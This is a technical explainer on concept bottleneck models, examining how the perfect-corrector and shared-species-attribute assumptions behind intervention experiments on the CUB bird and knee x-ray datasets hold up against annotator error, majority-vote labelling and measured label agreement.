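# How reliable are human concept labels for correcting AI models? Annotator error and the assumption that species share attributes

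## Correcting a model through its concepts, and the perfect corrector this assumes

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that reaches its answer in two stages. It first scores a list of concepts, which are properties that people can name, such as "has a black wing" or "shows a bone spur". It then computes the answer from those scores alone, so a person who notices a wrong score can overwrite it and let the model compute its answer again. Researchers call this intervention, and it accounts for much of the interest in CBMs as a tool for human oversight.

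Two-stage models of this kind existed by 2009 for faces and animals, but neural networks that predict the answer directly from pixels soon beat them on accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the design with modern networks and tested it on knee x-rays and photographs of birds.

Suppose the model grades a knee as severely arthritic, partly because it gives a high score to "bone spur". A radiologist sees that the supposed spur on the x-ray is an image artefact. She sets the score to zero, the second stage runs again, and the grade comes down. Or suppose the model scores the sheen on a crow's wing in hard sunlight as grey, and answers Gray Catbird. A birder changes the wing colour to black, and the answer changes to American Crow. The birder doesn't need to know the species to do this, which is part of the attraction, since many more people can recognise the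 colour of a wing than can tell 200 species apart.

Both stories assume that the person is right. In the 2020 experiments, every correction came from stored labels instead of a person, so the results depend on how accurate those labels were.

### The two halves of the model

A CBM has the form f(g(x)), where x is the image. The function g turns the image into one score per concept, ten for a knee and 112 for a bird, and f turns those scores into an answer. Each image also has a list of concept labels, c, and a right answer, y. Task accuracy measures how often f(g(x)) matches y. Concept accuracy measures how often the scores from g(x) match c, so its meaning depends heavily on where the labels in c came from.

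Training requires images that already carry both kinds of label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of going about it. An independent model learns its halves separately: g learns to predict the stored concepts from the image, f learns to predict the answer from the stored concepts, and the halves meet only at test time. A sequential model trains g in the same way but then trains f on the scores that g produces, so f can adapt to the mistakes g tends to make. A joint model trains both halves at once by minimising

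Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

where i runs over the images and j over the concepts, L_Y penalises wrong answers, L_C penalises wrong concepts, and λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ shrinks towards zero the joint model turns into an ordinary classifier whose middle layer need not mean anything to a human reader. As λ grows very large it approaches the sequential model.

The choice matters for corrections because it determines what f is trained on. In an independent model, f is trained on true concept values, so a corrected value is the kind of input it was trained to use. In a sequential or joint model, f is trained only on the scores of g, so a corrected value differs slightly from its training inputs.

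| Training | X-ray grade, root mean square error | Bird species, share wrong | Bird concepts, share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

Koh and colleagues measured these errors before any correction, on networks that are now old. The x-ray grade runs from 0 to 3. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knees, but it reduced accuracy on the birds by two to seven percentage points. The last column needs the most careful interpretation. Because of how the bird labels were made, getting about 97% of concepts right may not mean that a model identifies bird anatomy almost perfectly.

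### Correcting a knee x-ray

The program runs g on a test x-ray and gets ten concept scores. It replaces one score with the value stored in the dataset for that x-ray, runs f again and records the new grade. It then does the same for the other nine scores, one at a time, keeping the earlier corrections in place. Koh and colleagues set the order beforehand by correcting each concept alone on a validation set (images held back from training) and ranking the concepts by how much the grade improved.

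The stored value stands in for the radiologist. Koh and colleagues call this stand-in an oracle, a source that returns the true value of any concept on request.

Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the other CBMs with no corrections but did best with all ten concepts replaced, which is consistent with how it was trained.

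In one control experiment, Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on the x-rays with λ at 0.01, so that the grade counted for far more than the concepts. Correcting this model with the stored values slightly increased its error. The scores in its bottleneck no longer matched the concepts they were named after, so the correct value for "bone spur" was not the input f needed. Even a corrector who never errs can therefore make an answer worse. In a second control, they replaced the three-layer f with a single linear layer. Corrections then helped less, although accuracy before correction was about the same, and they could not explain why.

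The stored x-ray values come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients who had or were at high risk of knee osteoarthritis. The data cover 36,369 observations of 4,172 people. Two radiologists read each x-ray for the overall grade and for the narrowing of the joint space, and a third stepped in for certain kinds of disagreement. A single radiologist read everything else. Of the ten concepts that Koh and colleagues kept, two concern joint space and eight concern bone spurs or hardened bone, so the oracle's values for those eight are one radiologist's judgment.

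The study assessed the other concepts only in patients who at some point reached grade 2 on the original five-step scale in at least one knee. For everyone else, the dataset used by Koh and colleagues contains zeros, on the assumption that a feature nobody looked for was absent.

Koh and colleagues suggested that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, since most of the corrections came from single readers rather than a consensus. They added that showing this would take more careful human studies. Their caution is justified because radiologists use these same concepts when they assign the grade, so the stored bone-spur reading and the stored grade of a knee may share a reader's mistakes. A different radiologist correcting the model would make mistakes of her own.

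Unlike the bird labels, the x-ray labels each describe a particular image, even if they contain errors. Two knees with the same grade can have different concept values because someone looked at each one. Such labels are called image-level labels.

### How 312 bird attributes became 112 concepts

The bird photographs come from a dataset usually called CUB. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes its 11,788 pictures of 200 species, with about 60 pictures for most species. The team gathered the pictures from the photo site Flickr and took a vocabulary of attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. They then asked paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 28 multiple-choice questions about each picture. The question on belly colour has 15 options, and the options for all 28 questions make 312 yes-or-no attributes.

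The dataset places each body part at the median of five workers' clicks. But only one worker, not a birding expert, labeled the attributes in each picture. Workers also recorded how certain they were, on a scale that starts at "not observable". Wah and colleagues warned that annotations such as attributes and part positions are more prone to error and subjectivity than the species names.

So these too began as image-level labels, which Koh and colleagues found too noisy to use unprocessed. Some workers labeled a species' belly red, while others labeled it rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow pictures carry the label "black wing", every crow picture gets it; otherwise none does.

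Class-level labels give every picture of a species the same attributes, decided by majority vote, whatever an individual picture shows. If 31 of 60 crow pictures are labeled as having a black wing, the other 29 labels change from no to yes. If only 30 are, those 30 labels change from yes to no.

Koh and colleagues then dropped every attribute that, after voting, belonged to fewer than ten species, because there are too few positive examples of such attributes for a model to learn them. This left 112 of the 312 attributes.

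PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, part of an open-source library for this kind of model, lists all the surviving attributes. All 28 questions remain, but some have only one possible answer left, such as black for eye colour and notched for tail shape. Seven of the original fifteen colours remain for any part of the bird: black, white, grey, brown, buff, yellow, and blue (for the forehead and crown only). Red, rufous, orange and green are among the colours removed. The 200 species include the Cardinal, the Scarlet Tanager and the Vermilion Flycatcher, but a person correcting the model cannot tell it that any of them is red.

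A colour can disappear because few species have it. The vote could also remove it, since a species whose pictures split evenly between "red" and "rufous" may end up with neither.

### Correcting a bird

An intervention on CUB has more steps than one on an x-ray. "Wing colour: black" and "wing colour: grey" are separate yes-or-no concepts, but Koh and colleagues assumed that a birder would name the wing colour in a single reply, so they replaced each group of related concepts at once. They picked the groups in random order.

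For a chosen group, the program looks up the class-level labels of the bird's true species. It then checks CUB's visibility record. If the worker who labelled the picture could not see the part in question, the program sets the corrected value to 0, whatever the species label. This was meant to avoid the unrealistic case of a person correcting the colour of a wing they cannot see.

The values must then be in a form f can use. In an independent model, f learned from zeros and ones and can take them directly. In the sequential and joint bird models, f takes logits, which are unbounded scores that the sigmoid function would turn into probabilities. No finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so Koh and colleagues use the logits the model produced for that concept on the training images. They set the logit to the 95th percentile of these for "present" and the 5th for "absent",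 then run f again.

They called this choice ad hoc and suspected that it partly explained why corrections helped their sequential and joint models less than the independent one. To check, they trained a joint model whose f takes probabilities. It responded better to corrections, but its error without them was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the ordinary joint model.

Corrections raised accuracy on the birds substantially, but a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts, whereas the x-rays had needed only two single concepts. Koh and colleagues partly attribute this to the random order of the questions, many of which must have been irrelevant to the bird at hand.

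Two features of the procedure affect how to interpret that gain. The first is that hidden parts are labeled 0. Koh and colleagues used the visibility record only at test time, so a crow with its wings behind a branch counts as black-winged in training but gets a 0 for "black wing" in the test. That 0 means that the wing wasn't visible, while elsewhere in the data a 0 means that the species lacks the attribute.

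The other is more fundamental. To correct the wing colour of a crow, the program looks up the crow's row in a table of 200 species. Apart from the visibility check, nothing in the photograph affects the value returned, and choosing the right row requires knowing the species, which is what the model is meant to predict. A birder who does not know the species cannot use such a table and can only report what she sees. The experiment does not show what would happen if the light, the bird's age or her own perception led her to report a different value.

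Concept accuracy on CUB has the same weakness. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that a model that recognises the species could score 100% on class-level concepts by looking up that species' attributes, without examining the wing or the beak. A model could therefore reach the 97% in the table above either by detecting attributes such as black wings or by recognising species such as crows.

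### Two assumptions, and the exceptions already on record

Koh and colleagues themselves call the results of the bird experiment "still optimistic" because they took for granted that an expert never misjudges a concept and that any two birds of one species have identical attributes.

These are the assumptions of a perfect corrector and of shared attributes. The x-ray experiment needs only the first. The bird experiment needs both, and there they can conflict. If a bird does not look like most of its species, a birder with flawless eyesight will describe it accurately, but her report will differ from the class-level label and be counted as an error. So when a test on CUB finds that people disagree with the "true" concepts, further evidence is needed to determine whether the people or the labels are wrong.

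Koh and colleagues wrote that the approximation that birds of a species share the same attributes is mostly true for this dataset, except when parts are hidden from view or when birds differ by sex or age. None of these exceptions is unusual. Male red-winged blackbirds are black and females are streaked brown, so if most of the pictures show males, the majority vote labels every female black. Several of the gull species in CUB are mottled brown for their first years before they turn white and grey. Setting the concepts for hidden parts to zero partly deals with occlusion, though only at test time, and the procedure does not account for sex or age.

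The 2020 description of the assumption as "mostly true" did not include a number. Saralajew and colleagues have since found that class-level labels match the workers' original answers for about 82% of image-concept pairs, though the workers' own mistakes also affect this figure.

The labels have become standard. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) repeats both the vote and the cut to 112 concepts, arguing that the original labels are too noisy, and warns that voting can harm fairness in some cases. In *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024) used the 112 concepts to evaluate LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, as an annotator. They asked it whether each bird had each attribute. It found 92% of the attributes that the labels marked as present, but only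 21% of its yes answers agreed with the labels. Kim and colleagues concluded that LLaVA answers yes too readily, which is probably right. They also noted that the ground truth might not be completely accurate. Some of the false positives may have been attributes that were clearly visible in the picture but had been removed from the labels by the vote.

*SUB*, a 2025 benchmark of synthetic bird images with one attribute exchanged, calls training on class-level concepts "common practice". In its tests, models trained this way did not learn to recognise the concepts in general. In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues still described CUB as the main benchmark for CBMs. Researchers who load CUB through PyTorch Concepts get the files that Koh and colleagues prepared, in which the vote has already been applied to the concept labels.

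## The arithmetic of fallible corrections and majority votes

Correcting a model's concept values can't make them less accurate if the corrector never errs. But a person who sometimes errs can replace a right value with a wrong one. Whether her corrections help on average depends on how often she and the model are wrong, and on which concepts.

### When a correction breaks even

Suppose a person checks a model's value for a yes-or-no concept, such as "has a black wing", on every picture and overrides the model whenever she disagrees. Where she agrees, the two values are the same, so the final value is always hers. The concept's error rate therefore changes from the model's rate, m, to her rate, h, and the corrections help on average only if h is smaller than m.

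Human corrections can easily add more errors than they remove, as an invented example shows. A model scores 1,000 pictures and gets 100 wrong. A person then checks them all and errs on 20%, whether or not the model got them right. She fixes 80 of the model's 100 mistakes but also overrides 180 of its 900 right values. With the 20 mistakes she missed, 200 values are now wrong, twice as many as before.

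The independent bird model that Koh and colleagues trained got 3.4% of its concepts wrong, measured against class-level labels. To improve on the model by that measure, a person correcting every concept would have to get fewer than about one in 30 wrong.

Even when a person is equally accurate on present and absent attributes, her "present" replies can also be much less reliable than her "absent" ones. Koh and colleagues put the ratio of "present" to "absent" labels in the bird data at about 1 to 9 on average. Suppose a person errs 5% of the time on both present and absent attributes. Out of 1,000 attributes, she correctly reports 95 of the 100 that are present and wrongly reports 45 of the 900 that are absent as present. About a third of her "present" replies are wrong, compared with fewer than 1% of her "absent" replies.

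### Choosing which concepts to correct

Few people would go through all 112 concepts, so h and m have to be compared only on the concepts the person corrects. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* tested several rules for choosing them, including one that starts with the concepts whose scores are closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. With stored labels as the corrections, this rule halved the species error on CUB after 12 concepts, while correcting concepts in random order took 43.

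Correcting only the concepts a model is unsure about also lowers the accuracy a person needs to improve it. For example, a model might score 100 concepts and make 10 mistakes, 2 among the 80 it scores confidently and 8 among the 20 it scores close to 0.5. A person who errs 20% of the time on every concept, twice the model's overall rate, would leave 20 mistakes if she replaced all the values. If she replaced only the 20 uncertain ones, she would leave 4 mistakes there and 2 elsewhere, reducing the total from 10 to 6.

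This works only if she is no worse than usual on the uncertain concepts. A model may be unsure about a wing because it is blurred or in shadow, and then she may be unsure too. If she gets 9 of those 20 concepts wrong, 11 mistakes remain, and the model would have done better alone.

Research on learning to defer, which studies when a model should hand a case to a person, shows that the decision depends on the person's accuracy as well as the model's. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment and passes such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. The paper proves that relying on the model's uncertainty alone is equivalent to taking the person into account if her expected loss is the same on every case. An oracle meets this condition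 because it is always right, so tests with stored labels can ignore differences in the person's accuracy between cases.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best possible rule when all mistakes cost the same. For an input x, hand the decision over if

max_y P(y | x) ≤ P(the person is right | x)

The left side is the probability of the most likely answer given the input, and the right side is the person's chance of being right on that input. This is the same break-even condition, applied to each picture instead of on average. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) train models to make this choice separately for each concept.

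### Mistakes that the person and the model share

If the model and the person are both wrong about a yes-or-no concept, they give the same answer, so nothing prompts a correction. The table compares two invented cases. In both, the model is wrong on 10% of pictures and the person on 8%.

| Share of pictures | Errors independent | Errors mostly shared |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model is wrong, and the person fixes it | 9.2% | 4% |
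| Only the person is wrong, and she spoils a right value | 7.2% | 2% |
| Both are wrong | 0.8% | 6% |
| Wrong after correction | 8% | 8% |
| Wrong among the pictures where they agree | 1.0% | 6.4% |

The average benefit of replacement is the same in both columns because it depends only on the difference between the two error rates. But when errors are independent, a value that the person and the model both accept is wrong about 1 time in 100. When errors are mostly shared, it is wrong more than six times as often, even though they disagree less.

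Some evidence suggests that people and image classifiers make different mistakes. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) collected human and machine classifications of 4,800 images, many of them distorted by noise. They estimated that, given the true answer, the correlation between two classifiers' underlying confidence was about 0.4 for a person and a network, and about 0.7 for two people. Their participants named whole objects such as bears and ovens, and the networks are now old, so the figures may not apply to concepts like wing colour. A second model may be a less independent corrector than a person. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

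### Combining the two judgments

Replacing the model's score with the person's label discards what the model predicted, even when the model was nearly certain and the person is often wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, uses both the model's score and the person's error rate.

Suppose that the model gives "black wing" a probability of 0.9, and a person with a 20% error rate says the wing isn't black. (Both numbers are invented.) If the attribute is present, she says "absent" with probability 0.2. If it is absent, she does so with probability 0.8. Provided that her errors are independent of the model's, the combined probability that it is present is

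(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

Replacing the model's value with her answer would have set it to 0. Here her answer weakens the model's conclusion but doesn't reverse it. If a second independent person with the same error rate also said "absent", the probability would fall to 0.36.

If an annotator has a 20% error rate, her "absent" lowers the combined probability below one half only when the model's score was below 0.8, her own chance of being right. For a yes-or-no concept, rounding the Bayesian result therefore gives the same decision as Mozannar and Sontag's rule. But if the second stage of the CBM accepts probabilities, it can use the 0.69 directly and preserve the remaining uncertainty.

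Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, tested this kind of combination on ordinary image classification. They described each person by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the person gives each answer for each true class. In one of their examples, a person labels a picture of a bear as a dog, the model gives "bear" a probability of 0.78, and the combination still favours "bear", at 0.74. On one dataset, the people erred on 4.62% of images, the model on 6.10% and the combination on 2.85%. On a set of noisier images, the rates were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%. Ten labelled images were enough to estimate the parameters usefully. The model was less accurate than the people on both sets but still improved their answers, which replacing its answers with theirs could not do.

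The method requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 90% of the concepts scored at 0.9 are present. But neural networks tend to be overconfident. If only 70% of the concepts scored at 0.9 were present, the calculation for the black wing should have started from 0.7. The result would then have been 0.37, and the person's reply should have prevailed. Kerrigan and colleagues therefore adjust the model's probabilities before combining them.

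Independence is harder to ensure. Suppose that, among pictures the model scores at 0.9, the person errs on 17% of those where the model is right and 47% of those where it is wrong, so her overall error rate is still 20%. If she says "absent", the probability that the concept is present is 0.74, close to the 0.69 under independence. But if she says "present", the chance that both are wrong is 5.9%, compared with 2.7% under independence. Steyvers and colleagues estimate the correlation from data rather than assuming it is zero, and *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts their approach to people working with language models.

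The 2024 paper *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a theoretical reason to measure the two together. It considers yes-or-no decisions by several calibrated agents. Any strategy guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate agent must essentially always follow the same agent, except when another is completely certain. Good information about each agent separately is therefore not enough to combine them safely. The Bayesian formula avoids this limit by assuming something about how the agents' errors are related, so its benefits are not guaranteed if that assumption is false.

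### Voting on one photograph

Kerrigan and colleagues also point out that a weighted vote between only two predictors can never be more accurate than both of them. With three or more annotators, voting can help. If three people each err 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%

If each annotator is wrong 20% of the time, again an illustrative figure, a majority vote of five is wrong 5.8% of the time, and a vote of eleven about 1.2%. Voting increases the error when most people get a question wrong, as they might with "rufous". If each annotator is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 65% of the time.

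Voting also cannot remove an error that everyone makes. Suppose that in 10% of photographs the light makes a brown wing look black to all annotators, and that each annotator errs independently on about 11% of the rest, for an individual error rate of 20% overall. The majority vote of three annotators is then wrong in about 13% of photographs, and adding more annotators cannot bring that below 10%.

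An ordinary vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. They considered patient records, where the patient's true state may never be known. The procedure starts with a rough guess at the answers and uses it to estimate how often each observer confuses one value with another. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats these two estimates until they settle.

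Weighting votes by the resulting error rates can overturn a majority. For example, one annotator might err 5% of the time and two others 35% of the time. If the first says "absent", the other two say "present", and both values were equally likely beforehand, the probability of "present" is only about 0.15.

The procedure relies on agreement and disagreement between people, so several people must judge the same item. It also assumes that their errors are independent given the true answer. If they all make the same mistake, the procedure will treat it as correct. CUB has only one worker's answers per photograph, so a vote has to combine answers from different photographs of a species.

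### Voting across a species

Several people looking at one tern can establish its colour, but a vote over 60 photographs establishes only the most common colour in the species. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* gives the example of the black tern, which has black underparts in most of its CUB pictures but white in some.

Suppose that 60% of the photographs of a species show black underparts and 40% white. If every annotator is perfect, the vote is "black", and the label is wrong for 40% of the photographs. More annotators would only make the result more certain. If annotators err 20% of the time, the expected share of "black" labels is

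0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%

With enough photographs, the majority vote is still "black". The original labels were wrong for 20% of the photographs, and the vote raises that to 40%.

For a species in which every bird has black underparts, the same annotators choose "black" about 80% of the time, and the majority vote removes nearly all their mistakes. With many photographs, voting across a species reduces the error in a concept only if the share of birds that differ from the majority is smaller than the annotators' error rate. The red-winged blackbird could easily meet this condition for beak shape but not for plumage colour.

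The labels alone don't show which case applies. If 80% of a species' labels are "black", all the birds may be black and the annotators wrong 20% of the time. Or the annotators may be perfect and 20% of the birds white, or 10% of the birds may be white and the annotators wrong 12.5% of the time. The 82% match that Saralajew and colleagues found between class-level labels and workers' answers is ambiguous in the same way. Separating annotator error from real variation requires repeated judgments of the same photograph, or a more reliable judgment of it.

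The ambiguity also affects the break-even condition. A person who described every one of the invented terns correctly would have a 40% error rate on their underparts when scored against the class-level label, while a model that only looked up the species' attributes could have an error rate near zero. Letting this person correct the model would then appear to do more harm than good.

### From wrong concepts to a wrong answer

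Small error rates add up over a long list. If a person has a 5% chance of error on each of CUB's 28 groups of concepts, and her errors are independent, the chance that she gets all 28 right for a photograph is 0.95²⁸, or about 24%. With an error rate of 1%, that chance would be about 75%, and with 20%, about 0.2%. These rates are only illustrations. Independence matters too, because if all her mistakes fell in the same few bad photographs, an error rate of 5% could leave as many as 95% of photographs free of mistakes.

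The model's own errors probably cluster like this. If errors were independent, with a 3.4% chance of one on each of 112 concepts, only about 2% of birds would have a perfect list, and the average bird would have nearly four wrong concepts. Yet the independent model of Koh and colleagues named 76% of the birds correctly. According to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, even one wrong concept raises the species error on CUB by 25%, so the second stage can't simply be insensitive to mistakes. These figures better fit a model that tends to get a species' attributes either all right or many of them wrong together.

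How much damage a wrong concept does depends on the second stage. In the bird models of Koh and colleagues this is a single linear layer, which gives each species k the score

s_k = b_k + Σⱼ w_kj cⱼ

and picks the highest. Here cⱼ is the value of concept j, w_kj is the weight of that concept for species k, and b_k is a constant. Suppose that American Crow leads Gray Catbird by 2 points, and that "black wing" adds 1.5 to the crow's score and takes 1 from the catbird's. A person who wrongly changes it from 1 to 0 moves the difference by 2.5 points, and the catbird wins. If another concept adds 0.3 to both scores, she can get it wrong every time without affecting the choice between them.

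Her average error rate therefore doesn't determine whether the final answer improves. She could make more concept mistakes than the model and still raise task accuracy if they fall on concepts with little influence on the answer, or make fewer and lower it if they fall on influential ones.

Some rules for choosing concepts take this influence into account. One of them, which *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also lists, ranks each concept by the expected change in the answer:

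ĉ · D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ) + (1 − ĉ) · D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ)

Here ĉ is the model's probability that the concept is present, and ŷ is its current set of species probabilities. Setting the concept to 1 or 0 gives ŷ₁ or ŷ₀, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities move. The formula also uses ĉ as the probability that the corrector will say the concept is present, which makes sense only if the corrector is always right. If the corrector can make mistakes, the rule tends to select the concepts where a wrong reply can change the species prediction most.

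## How far human concept labels agree, in birds and in medicine

Whether corrections help depends on how often the person correcting the model is wrong, and the error rates used so far were assumed rather than measured. Measuring an error rate requires repeated judgments of the same image or a more reliable reference, and the bird and knee datasets contain fewer of these than one might expect.

### What CUB stores about each answer

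CUB records five things for each answer a crowd worker gave about a bird photograph, according to the documentation by Wah and colleagues: the photograph, the attribute, whether the worker marked it present, how certain she was, and how many seconds she took. Workers rated their certainty as not observable, guessing, probably or definitely.

Five workers clicked on the position of each body part, and Wah and colleagues used the spread of these clicks as the unit of error. On this scale an average worker is off by 1, and their automatic part detector was off by 2.47. The attributes have no such scale. If a worker calls a grey wing brown, there is no other worker's answer about that photograph to compare it with.

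CUB also includes a table showing the percentage of the time that people think each attribute is present in each species. A majority vote gives an attribute the same label whether that percentage is 51% or 99%.

### An 82% match between two sets of labels

In their audit of CUB, Saralajew and colleagues measured how much this vote changes. They paired every photograph with each of the 112 concepts, which makes about 1.3 million pairs, and counted how often the worker's answer equals the class-level label:

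Agreement(t) = share of pairs with worker certainty of at least t in which the two labels are equal

With every answer included, agreement is about 82%. With only the "definitely" answers, it is about 84%, and about 55% of the pairs remain.

Voting picks the more common value, so agreement on any attribute within a species can hardly fall much below half. The 82% is therefore roughly the average size of the majority. In a species with 60 photographs, about 49 workers would choose one value and 11 the other.

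Saralajew and colleagues give three causes for the remaining 18%. First, some parts are not visible in the image. A species may have a typical leg colour, and the class-level label marks that colour as present even when the legs are behind a branch or too small to see. Second, the vote removes real differences between birds of one species. Third, workers make errors. In one example, only the bird's head is visible, yet the worker filled in attributes of the body and tail.

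It is hard to tell how much each cause contributes, but the direction of the disagreements helps. In 64–65% of them, the worker marked the attribute present and the class-level label marks it absent. That is about 12 of every 100 pairs, compared with about 6 where the worker marked the attribute absent and the class-level label marks it present. Leaving a hidden part blank can only produce the second kind of disagreement, so it explains at most about a third of the total. Saralajew and colleagues call observability a primary cause of the noise, because agreement is lower for the parts that workers often could not see. That may be true for tails and wings, but in most disagreements the worker marked an attribute present, not absent.

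The certainty ratings support the same conclusion. Keeping only the "definitely" answers should remove nearly every part that a worker flagged as hidden, yet disagreement only falls from 18% to 16%. These figures imply that the less certain answers match the class-level labels about 80% of the time, compared with 84% for the certain ones. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is structural and that unsure workers do not explain it. They are probably right about the unsure workers, but a worker who mistakes buff for brown may be confident in the answer. The small effect of certainty could mean that most disagreements come from real variation, or that workers are poor judges of their own accuracy.

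The wording of the options can also create disagreements even when no bird is unusual and no worker is careless. Suppose 60 workers each choose one wing colour for a greyish-brown species, and 27 choose grey, 24 brown and 9 buff. No colour has a majority, so the class-level labels give the species no wing colour. All 60 workers then disagree with those labels, because each marked a colour as present that the labels mark as absent. Disagreements in this direction are the more common kind in the audit, although the published totals don't show how many arise this way.

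### How much agreement chance would produce

An agreement of 82% also means less than it seems to, because most attributes are absent from most birds. If 20% of the class-level labels were "present", someone who marked every attribute absent without looking at the pictures would match 80% of the labels.

Cohen's kappa is a standard way to correct for agreement that would occur by chance. It divides the observed agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so 0 means agreement is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect.

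κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 20% of class-level labels are "present", the direction of the disagreements implies that workers mark about 25% of attributes present. Two sets of labels with these shares would agree by chance on

0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 65%

of pairs, and kappa comes out at about 0.49. So the workers and the class-level labels achieve about half of the possible improvement over chance.

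The result is sensitive to the assumed 20%. Koh and colleagues report about one "present" label for every nine "absent" ones, but this is an average over concepts, in which rare concepts weigh heavily, so the overall share of "present" labels is probably above 10%. At 15%, kappa would be about 0.38, and the person who never looked would match the class-level labels more often than the workers do.

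### Four wrong concepts against twenty

The best-known figure for how well a CBM recognises bird concepts was measured against the same class-level labels. The independent model of Koh and colleagues got 3.4% of concepts wrong, or about 4 of the 112 on an average bird. A worker whose answers differ from those labels on 18% of concepts is marked wrong on about 20 of the 112, because she reports about 13 attributes that the labels lack and leaves out about 7 that they include.

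By the break-even rule, this worker should never correct the model's concept values. If she replaced all 112 values with her own, the number that differ from the class-level labels would rise fivefold.

This comparison shows that anyone who corrects the model by describing the photograph, as these workers did, will look far worse than the model when class-level labels are used for scoring. Simulated corrections drawn from those labels can't show this, because they always match the labels used for scoring.

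This doesn't establish that people identify birds' attributes less accurately than the model does. Some of the worker's 20 "errors" are correct descriptions, such as those of the black tern in its white plumage and the tail she marked absent because a branch hides it. Others are mistakes, but the workers had no training in birds, so a birder might make fewer. The model can also score well just by recognising the species.

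Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model that reported exactly what each picture shows would match the class-level labels on about 82% of pairs, so a model that scores far higher must be using cues to the species. The conclusion is plausible, but the exact ceiling depends on treating the workers' answers as the truth about each picture. If the workers are often wrong, a model that identified every attribute correctly could match the class-level labels more often than the workers' answers do. For a species whose birds all look alike and are fully visible, it would match every label, provided the vote had produced the right values.

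### How much birds of one species differ

Some of the variation that the vote removes is regular and well known to birders. The male American Goldfinch is bright yellow in summer and dull brown in winter. The male Scarlet Tanager loses his red in autumn and turns yellowish green, though he keeps his dark wings. The female is yellowish all year. A young Cooper's Hawk is brown with a streaked breast, and the adult is blue-grey above with reddish bars below.

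For such species, the class-level label can depend on the season in which the photographs were taken. If they were taken in January, every goldfinch could be labelled brown, even if annotators judged colour just as well.

Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, describe NABirds, a dataset of 48,562 photographs of North American birds with separate labels for these forms. Ornithologists at the Cornell Lab of Ornithology divided species into "visual categories" wherever sex, age or plumage makes birds look distinctly different. Two species of hawk, for example, became six categories. The ornithologists could change the list as they worked, and Van Horn and colleagues write that this knowledge would have been hard to capture without people who know birds.

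The paper reports 555 categories. The download page, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's *NABirds Dataset*, reports 400 species and mentions separate annotations for males, females and juveniles. That is about 1.4 categories per species, which means many species must have only one.

Sharing labels within a visual category would be clearly better than sharing them within a species, because a female blackbird would no longer be labelled with the males' colour. But a shared label would still mark a perched bird's legs as visible when leaves cover them, and it would still not account for hard sunlight or an unusual individual. NABirds also can't simply replace CUB in tests of CBMs, because it annotates only the category, the bird's bounding box and the positions of 11 parts. Someone would have to add concepts such as wing colour.

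Birds may also vary less in CUB than they do in life. Its photographs came from Flickr searches, and workers voted on whether each result showed the right species. Experts who checked the raw search results found that the workers had rejected, on average, 11.6% of the correct pictures of each species. Van Horn and colleagues add that the rejected pictures tended to be the most difficult ones. They don't say how many showed females, young birds or winter plumage, but a worker who compares a picture with a typical example could easily reject a bird that looks different. If so, people who photograph birds in the field would disagree with class-level labels more often than the workers in CUB do.

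The Cornell experts also checked the species labels in all of CUB and found 494 photographs under the wrong species, a little over 4% of the dataset. Of these, 242 showed another of the 200 species and 252 showed none of them. Each of these birds gets the class-level labels of the wrong species. This can explain only a small part of the 18% disagreement. Even if every concept label on these photographs were wrong, they would add about 4 percentage points, and most pairs of species share many attributes, so many of the labels would still be correct.

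### Crowd workers compared with birders

The 18% would be easier to interpret if someone had asked crowd workers and birders the same questions about attributes. Van Horn and colleagues did compare the two groups, but on the related tasks of naming species and locating body parts.

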